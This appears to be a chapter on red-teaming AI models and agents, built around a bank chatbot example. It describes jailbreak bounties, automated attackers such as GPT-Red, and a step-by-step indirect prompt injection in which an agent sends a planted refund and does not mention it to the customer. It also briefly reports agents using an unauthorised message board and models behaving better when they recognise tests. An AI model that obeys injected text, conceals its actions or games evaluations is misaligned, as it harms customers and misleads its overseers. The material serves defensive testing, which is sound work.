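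Suppose the testers then make 2,000 attempts on the protected model, and an automated judge marks 150 as successes. Reviewers read all 150 and confirm 90. They also read 200 of the 1,850 answers that the judge considered harmless, and find that 4 of them are harmful. If that sample is typical, the judge missed about 37:

4 ÷ 200 × 1,850 = 37

The team's best estimate is therefore 127 successes. The engineers repairing the model care more about how many different methods worked. The 90 confirmed successes might come from only six methods, because testers repeat a trick once it works. The report should describe each method, the model version and settings, how often the method worked when repeated, and how harmful the answer could be. It should also list the requests that nobody got the model to answer and the hours spent on each, because a month of failed attempts is much stronger evidence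 that the model will refuse a request than an afternoon of them.

### Crowds, enthusiasts and bounty hunters

In a 2022 study, Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers attack language models. At each turn of a conversation, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Models trained on human feedback were harder to attack at larger sizes, but plain language models were not. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the data mostly reflects the ideas of a small group. Reviewers who later read some of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

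For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2025), Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models for work or for fun, and sorted the attacks into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Most interviewees worked by hand, out of curiosity, and borrowed tricks from each other online. The interviews took place around the release of ChatGPT, so many of the tricks are obsolete, but automated attackers now use the same method of trying something, studying the reply and changing the approach.

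Anthropic has paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, an especially serious kind of failure. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question, so an attacker can use it throughout a long project. To block them, Anthropic built classifiers, separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. It trained the classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution.

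*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first test, a bounty programme that Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers. Participants received a description of how the defence worked and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that collecting the answers would not be dangerous. Nobody got all ten answered with a single jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours participants spent partly from a survey, and the upper end of their range is more than twice the lower.

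That version also refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week and invited the public to get through eight levels of questions. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The stricter system's perfect result was therefore a poor guide to how a version that customers could use would perform.

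The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it, which makes it harder to hide a harmful request by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Testers had direct API access and worked on eight target questions. A language model graded their results against lists of key facts that Anthropic had drawn from unprotected models' answers.

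| Campaign | People | Effort | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | 324 crowdworkers | 38,961 conversations | A harmful reply, as rated by the worker | Many successes; models trained on human feedback resisted better as they grew |
| First classifier bounty | 183 active testers | About 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242–7,417) | One method for ten weapons questions | None found |
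| Public demonstration, 2025 | 339 participants | About 3,700 hours | Passing eight levels | Four people passed; one universal jailbreak |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Bounty hunters | About 1,700 hours, largely self-reported | One method for eight questions | One high-risk flaw, no universal jailbreak |

These campaigns tested the model and its filters together, so they show little about how the model would behave if the filters failed. A prize for a universal jailbreak also gives people little reason to report a method that works on only one question.

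Specialists can tell a working answer from a plausible one, and they also look for universal jailbreaks. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had expert testers attack GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, they found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Competitions produce more varied attacks because hundreds of participants bring ideas that no small team would have had. Automated attackers can try thousands of variations on an idea, but they pursue only the goals they are given.

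### The automated loop

In automated red teaming, an attacker model proposes an input, the target answers, a grader scores the answer, and the attacker uses the score to improve its next attempt. The simplest method is to show the attacker its earlier failures and ask for another version. This leaves the attacker's weights unchanged, so it starts afresh on the next job. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the weights, so the attacker keeps what it has learned.

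An attacker model rewarded only for success may keep repeating what works. If requests disguised as fiction succeed against the bank's model 30% of the time, and new approaches mostly earn no reward, the attacker may produce 10,000 stories and never try a request in another language. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier methods usually achieved either variety or effectiveness, but not both. Their method first generates a wide range of attack goals and then trains an attacker to pursue them.

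### GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained an attacker on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI uses internally, mainly to find prompt injections. In most exercises it may alter only one thing that the target reads, such as a search result, the body of an email or a few unimportant files. Training repeats these steps:

1. A program picks a task, a model to attack (the defender), a place to insert text and a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address.
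2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. These trial runs earn no reward.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it, with no reward, if it has changed anything a real attacker could not reach.
4. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the original task.
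6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

The defender has to finish its task because it could otherwise win by refusing to read any email. Both sides learn during this training, called self-play, so an attack that works today may fail after the next round, and GPT-Red then has to find another. When the researchers used a single defender, the attacks often narrowed to one type. In an experiment with nine fixed defenders, an early version of GPT-Red learned to look for each one's weakness, and many of its attacks failed against the others.

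GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5. It was trained against OpenAI's earlier models as defenders, on tasks adapted from ordinary training in web browsing, email, coding and the use of other tools. The training used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run, but they give no absolute figure for the computing power.

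GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that imitates the target's private reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's text as its own earlier reasoning. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), an early version succeeded with this attack more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red also attacked a vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, much as Karger and Schell had rehearsed in Rome, and then got the real agent to cut a price and cancel another customer's order.

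OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a 2025 public competition on prompt injection to compare GPT-Red with people. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while the human contestants succeeded in 13%. Part of this gap probably comes from the set-up. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it could submit only one attack, and did considerably better once it could practise on the target. In training, GPT-Red could often see the target's whole record of actions and its token probabilities, which most criminals could not see. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

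OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and measured how well it resisted:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, in which a message to the model tries to override higher-ranking instructions | 0.05% succeeded |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks that OpenAI kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
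| The human contestants' original attacks | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |

The 0.05% figure comes from tests against an attacker whose methods GPT-5.6 was trained against. The model failed between 11% and almost half of the time on material OpenAI kept out of training, although faulty test items account for some of those failures. The perfect score against human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the contestants wrote the attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

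Outsiders can't check most of this. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, which is reasonable, but it also ran the copy of the competition, trained the defenders and graded the results. The claim that GPT-5.6 lost no general ability in the process also comes from OpenAI. Its two accounts differ on whether earlier versions of GPT-Red first helped to train GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3. Independent testers could check the defence without access to GPT-Red by attacking GPT-5.6 with their own methods.

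The defence is also specific to the attacks used in training. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less practice with images, long conversations and jailbreaks. A model that ignores a stranger's instructions in an email may still exceed the limits its developer set. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Llama Scout in three hours

A company without OpenAI's budget can have an agent run existing attack methods. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, tested Meta's Llama Scout this way, using an agent that their company, Dreadnode, offers to red teams. The operator described the aims in ordinary language and wrote no code. The agent pursued 68 harmful goals with three search methods, one of which gradually leads the conversation from harmless questions to harmful ones. It tried requests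 both undisguised and disguised in four ways, including role play and translation. In about three hours, it completed 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials.

Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, which matches the 573 "findings" from 674 attacks. Yet the system graded only 401 attacks as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones:

573 − (401 + 20) = 152

It also rated exactly 152 findings as low in severity. The 85% therefore seems to include 152 attacks that ended in a refusal. Full jailbreaks alone give a rate of 59.5%, and adding partial ones raises it to 62.5%. The separate search methods have success rates of 100%, 100% and 96%. These can't average to 85%, so the researchers must have counted them differently, perhaps by goal.

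Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the answers. If it tends to mistake an alarming tone for usable content, it would write attacks that elicit that tone and then grade the answers highly. Dheekonda and colleagues accept that automated judges can exaggerate severity, and their software lets a person correct the grades. Even if a quarter of the 401 jailbreaks were misgraded, about 300 would remain, still a bad result for Llama Scout.

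The agent may not do as well against a current leading model. Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from 2025, and the test used three of more than 45 available attack methods. The claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours also lacks a timed comparison with human experts. Dheekonda and colleagues expect a full assessment to take days. The bank could use an agent like this to repeat known attacks with little effort after each change to the model, leaving specialists more time for new ones.

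### What system cards disclose

Developers publish some of their test results in a system card, a document released with a new model. The formats differ. VentureBeat contrasted OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5 with Anthropic's 153-page card for Claude Opus 4.5, which gave success rates for attackers allowed up to 200 attempts.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its safety overview credits "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing", and OpenAI says it retried known jailbreaks and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names two outside evaluators of the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends), AISI and Apollo Research. Customers can't tell from a refusal rate who wrote the attacks,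 how long the attackers had, or whether they faced the model alone or with every filter around it.

The improvement did not carry over smoothly to the next model. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's admission that it had changed the refusal boundaries of both new models "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its refusal rate in the laboratory will overstate how often it refuses in ordinary use.

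Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". Less severe jailbreaks may still exist, and the strength of this finding depends on how thoroughly people searched. Anthropic also tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards in its products. In this test, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison and helped most often with legitimate security work. These results are compatible with the jailbreak finding because they concern different layers of protection.

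Outside testers don't always get the model that customers will use. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing an early version is a poor check on what the released model will refuse.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, by Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover scope, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Customers could learn more from these assessments than from system cards, depending on how much the assessors are allowed to publish.

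### Missing languages and harms

Attackers can use any language the model understands, but developers do most safety training in English. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. They got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time when they could choose among several of these languages. Current models may do better, but a developer has to test each language to know. Dheekonda and colleagues disguised their 68 goals by translating them, a method that can reveal weak refusals in another language but misses harms that nobody thought of in English.

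Cultural knowledge also affects grading. Some of the bank's customers may send money home through hawala, a network of brokers who settle debts among themselves without moving cash across borders. It is legal in some countries and restricted in others. A grader who has never heard of it might mark an ordinary explanation of it as money-laundering advice, or miss that the model has told a customer to do something illegal where they live. In late 2024 the Singapore government ran a red-teaming contest in which people from nine Asian countries tested models for cultural stereotypes in English and in their own languages. The bank could do something similar with staff from the communities it serves.

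Some types of harm also get less attention because they are hard to score. A program can check whether an agent deleted a file or sent data to a certain address, so an attacker like GPT-Red can practise on such goals millions of times. It is much harder to score whether a month of conversations has made a lonely customer dependent on a chatbot. Adding more requests doesn't necessarily solve this. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used 7,826 harmful requests, but all of them came from ten preselected categories. Averages across categories can also hide changes. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

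A better attacker does not settle which answers count as harmful. OpenAI's attackers often exploited unclear rules. In one case, the system's instructions banned Unicode symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grader counted the reply as a violation, although a customer who wrote in Chinese would be unlikely to object to it. In the Llama Scout test, a job advertisement with gendered language and a complete ransomware program both scored 1.0, the maximum. The system put them in different severity classes, but someone had to decide how far apart those classes should be.

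The same answer can be harmful to give to one person and useful to another. Anthropic notes that security professionals routinely break into systems, and that context and authorisation separate this from crime. It expected to block requests for help with such work in Claude Fable 5 until it could better restrict access to trusted people. A red team that counts every working exploit as a failure will favour blocking, while one that also counts refusals to legitimate testers may favour a looser policy.

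The bank can settle part of this before the attacks begin. It could give 50 borderline answers to a fraud investigator, a compliance lawyer and a branch employee, and ask each separately which ones the model should never have given. If they disagree about 15 of the answers, the bank should rewrite its rule and repeat the exercise with new examples, because an automated attacker would otherwise spend much of its time on those disputed cases.

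## Testing the finished application and its agents

A model can refuse every request the bank's testers prepare and still send money to a thief once the bank connects it to the refund tool. When the team tested the model alone, the testers wrote everything it read. In the finished application, it also reads help pages, the stored conversation and whatever its tools return, and strangers may be able to alter some of that text. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but on an average of 3.77% of those that came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The two tests used different attacks, so the rates don't show exactly how much weaker the model is against indirect ones, but a team that tested it only through the chat would have greatly overestimated its security.

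### A banking chatbot with a forged history

*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a case similar to the bank's. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, attacked a banking chatbot that had not yet gone live. The user's side of the application sent the conversation history back to the server in an easily edited format. The testers added forged messages that appeared to come from the system's operator, and the model followed them, which let the testers make unauthorised changes to accounts. They had also found an exposed interface that let them send commands to the database and control its server without going through the model.

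More tests of the model alone would probably have missed both flaws. A model should follow the operator's messages, and in such tests the tester writes those messages and knows they are genuine. In the bank's application, the code around the model let a customer write them. Daniels and Muneer recommend that the server sign the history so it can detect changes, and that it discard any message from the user's side that is marked as coming from the system. The bank could also keep the history on its own server and never accept it from the customer.

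Strict code can also compensate for a weak model. For example, a payment system might refund each charge only once and only to the account that paid it.

### One injection, from help page to payment

In this example the bank has not yet added that protection, and an indirect prompt injection passes through the application like this:

1. An attacker with a contractor's stolen password adds an instruction to the help page on card fees.
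2. A customer asks whether she can get a €12 fee back. The application fetches the page and puts it in the model's input, next to the bank's instructions and her question.
3. The model treats the planted sentence as an instruction and writes a request for the refund tool to send €190 to the attacker's account.
4. The application forwards the request to the payment system under the agent's identity.
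5. The payment system checks only that the amount is below €200, and pays.
6. The agent tells the customer how to reclaim her €12 and doesn't mention the payment.

The bank could stop the attack at several of these points, though every control has gaps:

| Where | Control | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, the edit | A second member of staff approves changes to help pages | An instruction that the reviewer overlooks |
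| Step 2, the model's input | A model without tools reads the page and passes on only the fee's name, amount and deadline | A false amount or deadline |
| Step 3, the model | Training and filters against injected instructions | A new type of attack |
| Step 4, the request | The refund tool accepts only the number of an existing charge; the bank's records supply the amount and the account | A refund the customer wasn't owed, paid to her own account |
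| Step 5, the payment | The payment system allows one refund per charge and enforces a daily total | Improper refunds that stay below the total |
| Before the money leaves | A clerk approves the refund | A payment that a hurried clerk doesn't check |

The control at step 2 keeps untrusted text away from the model that can take actions. A weaker version puts markers around the help page and tells the model to treat the text between them only as information. The model may still follow instructions in the page, because the markers and the page reach it through the same channel. However, full separation can lose useful information. If the page mentions an exception for students and the designers left no field for exceptions, the agent won't receive it.

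*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* advises engineers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information in that input. On this assumption, the bank should leave the customer's full account history out of the model's input when she asks about a single fee.

The red team can test the controls at steps 4 and 5 without a model. A tester connects directly to a test copy of the refund tool and asks it to pay a stranger, refund the same charge twice, or process a thousand requests in a minute. If the payment system rejects all of these, an injection that makes the model send the same requests will also fail.

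Human approval should be tested separately. If the clerk's screen shows only the agent's explanation for a refund, an injection can make the agent write a convincing false one, so the screen should also show the payment record. The testers could mix 10 false refunds into a day's queue of 200 and count how many false and genuine refunds the clerks reject. They should also test each control with the others switched off. Otherwise a careful reviewer at step 1 would stop the attack, and nobody would learn that the payment system accepts any refund below €200.

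Permissions can't block an action that the agent needs for its normal work. An email assistant has to be able to mark messages as read, but in one contest scenario the attacker uses this ability to hide an urgent deadline from the user. At the bank, a planted instruction could make the agent give customers a criminal's phone number as the fraud hotline. The agent needs no tool to do this, so the bank would need a separate check that its answers contain only approved phone numbers and links.

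### What Microsoft found

Microsoft's red team starts from the harm an attacker could cause and works back to the ways they could cause it. It describes each operation by the system tested, the person the team imitates, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The person imitated may be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

The team found the outdated copy of FFmpeg, the video-processing program, by scanning the services behind an AI application. It then uploaded a malicious file, as any customer could, and looked for details of internal resources in the application's response. An attacker could have used the flaw to reach systems closed to outsiders and possibly gain higher privileges. Microsoft's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The isolation should also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws in FFmpeg.

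In another operation, the team combined several weaknesses. They used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of the application's internal functions, then used an indirect injection to get the model to write a script that called those functions. The team ran the script and extracted users' private data. A tester who only checked whether the model refused harmful questions could easily have missed this, since a request to write a short script looks harmless.

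Microsoft's paper is a set of observations with no comparison group, which doctors would call a case series. Such a paper can establish that a type of failure occurs in real products, and its details can help other teams look for the same failure, but it can't establish how common the failure is. The paper presents five full case studies from more than 80 operations. Four concern what a model will write or draw, and only the FFmpeg case concerns an ordinary software flaw. Microsoft chose the cases to illustrate its lessons, so this one-in-five share can't be used to estimate the proportion of flaws in its AI products that are ordinary ones.

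Its claim that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones is also expert testimony. A table listing the hours spent and the severity of the findings for every operation would be much stronger evidence, but companies rarely publish one. Feffer and colleagues, who compiled their own cases from public reports, also note that industry teams don't disclose all their methods.

### Two public competitions

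Competitions provide the counts that a case series lacks. The security company Gray Swan runs Arena, a platform where participants attack AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long contest held there in spring 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later one that covered only indirect attacks.

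| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models behind the agents | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44, with simulated tools | 41: 18 with various tools, 15 in coding, 8 using a computer screen |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| What counted as success | The agent broke its stated policy, according to an automated judge, with human experts for appeals | In most scenarios, the agent took the harmful action and its final answer concealed this |
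| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate by model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

The range for the 2025 contest comes from Gray Swan. Every model in that contest failed repeatedly. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These figures can't use the same base as the table, because Zou and colleagues report an overall rate of 12.7% in this breakdown, while 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%.

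In the later contest, a participant could try an attack, read the agent's response and decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts, so the success rate was 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's visible answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass both judges.

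Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, which attackers beat in 13 of the 37 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used for their results. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed in all 37. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, so participants did not seem to be running out of attacks. One attack template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

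Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also suggests that attacks transfer more readily from stronger models to weaker ones than the reverse. An attack developed against a stronger model may therefore well work on the bank's model.

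### From contest rates to the bank's risk

Contestants had advantages that most criminals lack. In the later contest, they could see the user's whole conversation with the agent and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off filters that normally protect their models, and switched off extended reasoning in most of the models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

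That seems too strong, partly because the contest's definition of success excludes some harmful failures. The bank loses its €190 even if the agent admits to the payment, but the contest doesn't count that as a successful attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but met the other criteria in only about half of those. Opus 4.5 met them in 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of all attempts, not just the 0.5% counted as successful.

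The rates also count every failed draft, but a criminal would reuse the one that worked. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker needs about 200 attempts to find one that works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again. If an attacker put such an attack on a help page that is loaded in 1,000 customer conversations a day, it could work in hundreds of them. The real number would probably be lower, because the contest attacks were written for one known conversation and each customer asks something different.

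The design of the scenarios matters even more. One agent in the 2025 contest was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records. Its instructions prohibited looking up anyone except the current user, but the lookup tool took a patient's number as its input and the model supplied that number. A hospital could have the application fill in the number from the user's login instead. Another agent sold insulin, and contestants had to make it charge at least $350 a vial, although the legal limit was $35. An ordinary price check in the sales software would have prevented that.

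These contests mostly measure how well a model enforces rules by itself. That makes them useful for choosing a model, but the bank can't multiply a contest rate by its number of conversations to estimate its losses. It would need to run similar attacks on its own application with the permissions in place.

Some contests come closer to this. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes one where researchers attacked specific defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) includes another with five defences, where an attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's original task. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan reran its injection contest several times up to August 2026 and has since set up a bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools.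 On 20 October, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge, the company's largest prize pool so far.

Gray Swan has an interest in how these contests turn out. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that AI laboratories provide most of its revenue and that it uses contest data to train the attack and defence products it sells. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. These ties give outsiders a reason to look closely at which scenarios the company chooses. They cast little doubt on whether an individual attack worked, because a program checked most of the actions and government institutes in the US and UK received the data.

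### The machines underneath

An attacker may target the machines that run the application instead of the application itself. The bank's red team should look first at credentials. The application needs a password to use the payment system, but that password should never appear in the model's input, because an attacker might get the model to repeat it. Testers can search stored inputs for passwords. They can then take control of the application server in a test environment and list everything else its accounts can open, to check, for example, that a server that answers questions about fees can't read the backups.

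Investigators need logs of what the model read, but full logs contain customers' names, debts and account numbers. The testers can hold a conversation as an invented customer and then check which staff accounts have access to it in the logs. They should also try to delete a log entry using the agent's identity. If they succeed, an attacker who controls the agent could remove the evidence of a refund.

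To test whether the application keeps customers' information separate, the team needs at least two invented customers. One tells the agent something unique, such as the name of a boat, and the other tries to get the agent to reveal it. The team should repeat this with hundreds of conversations at once, because software that mixes up sessions may do so only under heavy load. The team should also test each store that conversations share, including the agent's long-term memory and any answers the application caches to save money.

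Encryption doesn't always keep conversations private. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* cites research by Weiss and colleagues on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. An eavesdropper who couldn't decrypt the traffic could still observe the length of each token as the answer arrived, and reconstruct much of the text from those lengths. The model was working normally, so the remedy was to change how the service transmitted its answers, for example by padding them to hide the token lengths.

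Sinha and colleagues list the theft of model weights and training data among the familiar security risks that AI makes worse. If the bank's fine-tuned model has 70 billion weights stored in two bytes each, the file is 140 gigabytes. An attacker could copy it in about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but would need 31 hours if the bank limited outgoing traffic from that storage to 10 megabits per second. The red team can test for this theft safely by trying to copy a file of random numbers of the same size to an outside machine the bank owns. It uses each type of staff account in turn and records whether anyone notices before the copy is complete.

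### Several agents at once

Suppose the bank adds a second agent that reads customers' emails and summarises them for the refund agent. The email agent can't pay anyone, so testing it alone would reveal little risk. But an instruction hidden in an email may survive into the summary, and the refund agent may give the summary more weight than a stranger's email. This would let an attacker use the refund agent's permissions through the email agent. The bank can reduce this risk by labelling all text with its original source and keeping the label when an agent rewrites the text.

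Injected instructions can also spread. Dziemian and colleagues cite work by Stav Cohen and colleagues on "worms", attacks that make an agent pass the same instructions on to other agents. Whether a worm grows depends on how many new agents each compromised agent compromises on average:

R = messages sent × probability that a recipient obeys and passes the instructions on

Suppose, as an invented example, that each infected agent sends 20 messages and 4% of recipients obey. Each infected agent then infects an average of 0.8 others (R = 0.8), and the worm tends to die out after reaching an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. With 30 messages, R is 1.2 and the worm can keep spreading. The formula assumes that each message reaches a different agent, but the example shows why limiting messages between agents can help even if no agent becomes harder to fool. Testers can estimate the number of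 messages and the share of recipients that obey by planting a harmless instruction in an isolated copy of the system, such as one that adds a code word to the next message, and counting how many agents repeat it.

Agents can also influence one another without an outside attacker, as OpenAI's agents did on their unauthorised message board in July 2026. A red team should therefore let the agents work together for hours on ordinary tasks, including some that are impossible, and check whether any agent uses a permission on behalf of another agent that lacks it.

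A bank might use one agent to check another's work. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses, which is a reason to choose a checker from a different developer. But the template that worked on nine models suggests that changing developers won't always be enough.

### Whether the defenders notice

A full exercise also tests the people and alarms around the agent. Most of the bank's staff don't know about the exercise. The planted instruction makes the agent send money only to a test account, during conversations with invented customers. The team measures how long the defenders take to notice the attack, stop the payments and find the cause.

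Customers may not report an attack. In step 6 of the example, the customer got a correct answer about her €12 and had no reason to complain. Dziemian and colleagues point out that the action histories many agents show users are usually too long and complicated for a person to check. Daniels and Muneer recommend sending application and infrastructure logs to one central monitoring system. At the bank, staff could then connect an unusual help-page edit with an unusual refund an hour later.

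Suppose the red team plants its instruction on a help page at 9:00 on a Monday. At 11:30 the fraud team notices twelve refunds to the same account, and at 12:10 it blocks that account. Nobody on the fraud team knows that a help page can cause a refund, so they assume that twelve customers were lying, and the instruction stays on the page until Wednesday. During those two days an attacker could switch to another account.

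To find the cause, investigators could disconnect the refund tool and rerun one of the saved conversations 20 times with the help page and 20 times without it. If the model requests the false refund 11 times with the page and never without it, the page is almost certainly responsible. A single rerun could mislead them because the model might not follow the instruction that time. The test works only if the bank has kept the complete input and can still run the same version of the model.

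The red team should also look at what the defenders shut down. Switching off the whole agent would stop the attack but leave thousands of customers without answers. Switching off only the refund tool would stop the payments but leave the page in place for any other agent that reads it. The defenders then have to find every conversation in which the agent loaded the altered page, even if no refund followed, because the instruction may have made the agent do something else. If the logs record only the page's address and not its text at the time, the defenders can't tell which conversations included the altered version.

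## How a red-team result differs from a benchmark score

Suppose the bank's managers now have two numbers that seem to measure the same thing. The base model's developer advertises that the model refused 98% of the harmful requests in a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that testers apply in the same way to every system. The bank's red team estimates that 127 of its 2,000 attempts to get money-laundering advice succeeded, or about 6%. The red team's failure rate is about three times the benchmark's, but the two numbers can't show what fine-tuning did, because the people who wrote the benchmark's requests hadn't seen the model, while the red team repeated whatever had started to work.

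| | Benchmark | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often does the system fail on these cases? | Can an attacker with this access and this much time make the system fail, and how? |
| Choice of cases | The authors fix them in advance | The testers go wherever they expect a failure |
| Adaptation | None, since every system gets the same cases | Each attempt can depend on the last reply |
| Repeatability | Anyone with the cases and the scoring program can run it again | Others can replay an attack, but not the search that led to it |
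| Comparability | Good, if the settings are the same and the grader is equally accurate for each system | Poor, unless the teams had the same goals, access, budget and graders |
| Conclusion if the system does well | It seldom fails on cases like these | This team found no way in |
| Conclusion if the system does badly | It often fails on cases like these | At least one way in exists, and the report describes it |

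A red team deliberately chooses an unrepresentative sample. Tax inspectors who audit only suspicious returns find more fraud per audit than they would by picking returns at random, but nobody could estimate the country's total fraud from their results. For the same reason, the bank can't multiply the red team's 6% by its number of customers. The benchmark may not represent those customers either, since its requests were chosen for being easy to write and score.

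Many red-team exercises don't need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise success rates only where someone wants to compare them. They accept that much red teaming serves as an "existence proof", producing examples of bad behaviour and revealing problems nobody had thought of.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If s of n attempts succeed, the attack success rate is s/n. It describes a single attempt, but most attackers can try again. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives

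chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Now suppose the 1% is an average over many forbidden requests. Half of them never work (p = 0), and the other half work 2% of the time. A tester who tries every request once would still expect a success rate of 1%. But if the tester tries each one 100 times, the share of requests that work at least once is

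½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

More attempts can never raise this above 50%. In general, for the same average chance of success, fewer targets eventually fail when the chances vary between targets. An attacker who doesn't care which target fails can get around this by switching between targets. If they spread 100 attempts evenly over both kinds of request, about 50 attempts have a 2% chance each, and the chance of at least one success is back to 64%.

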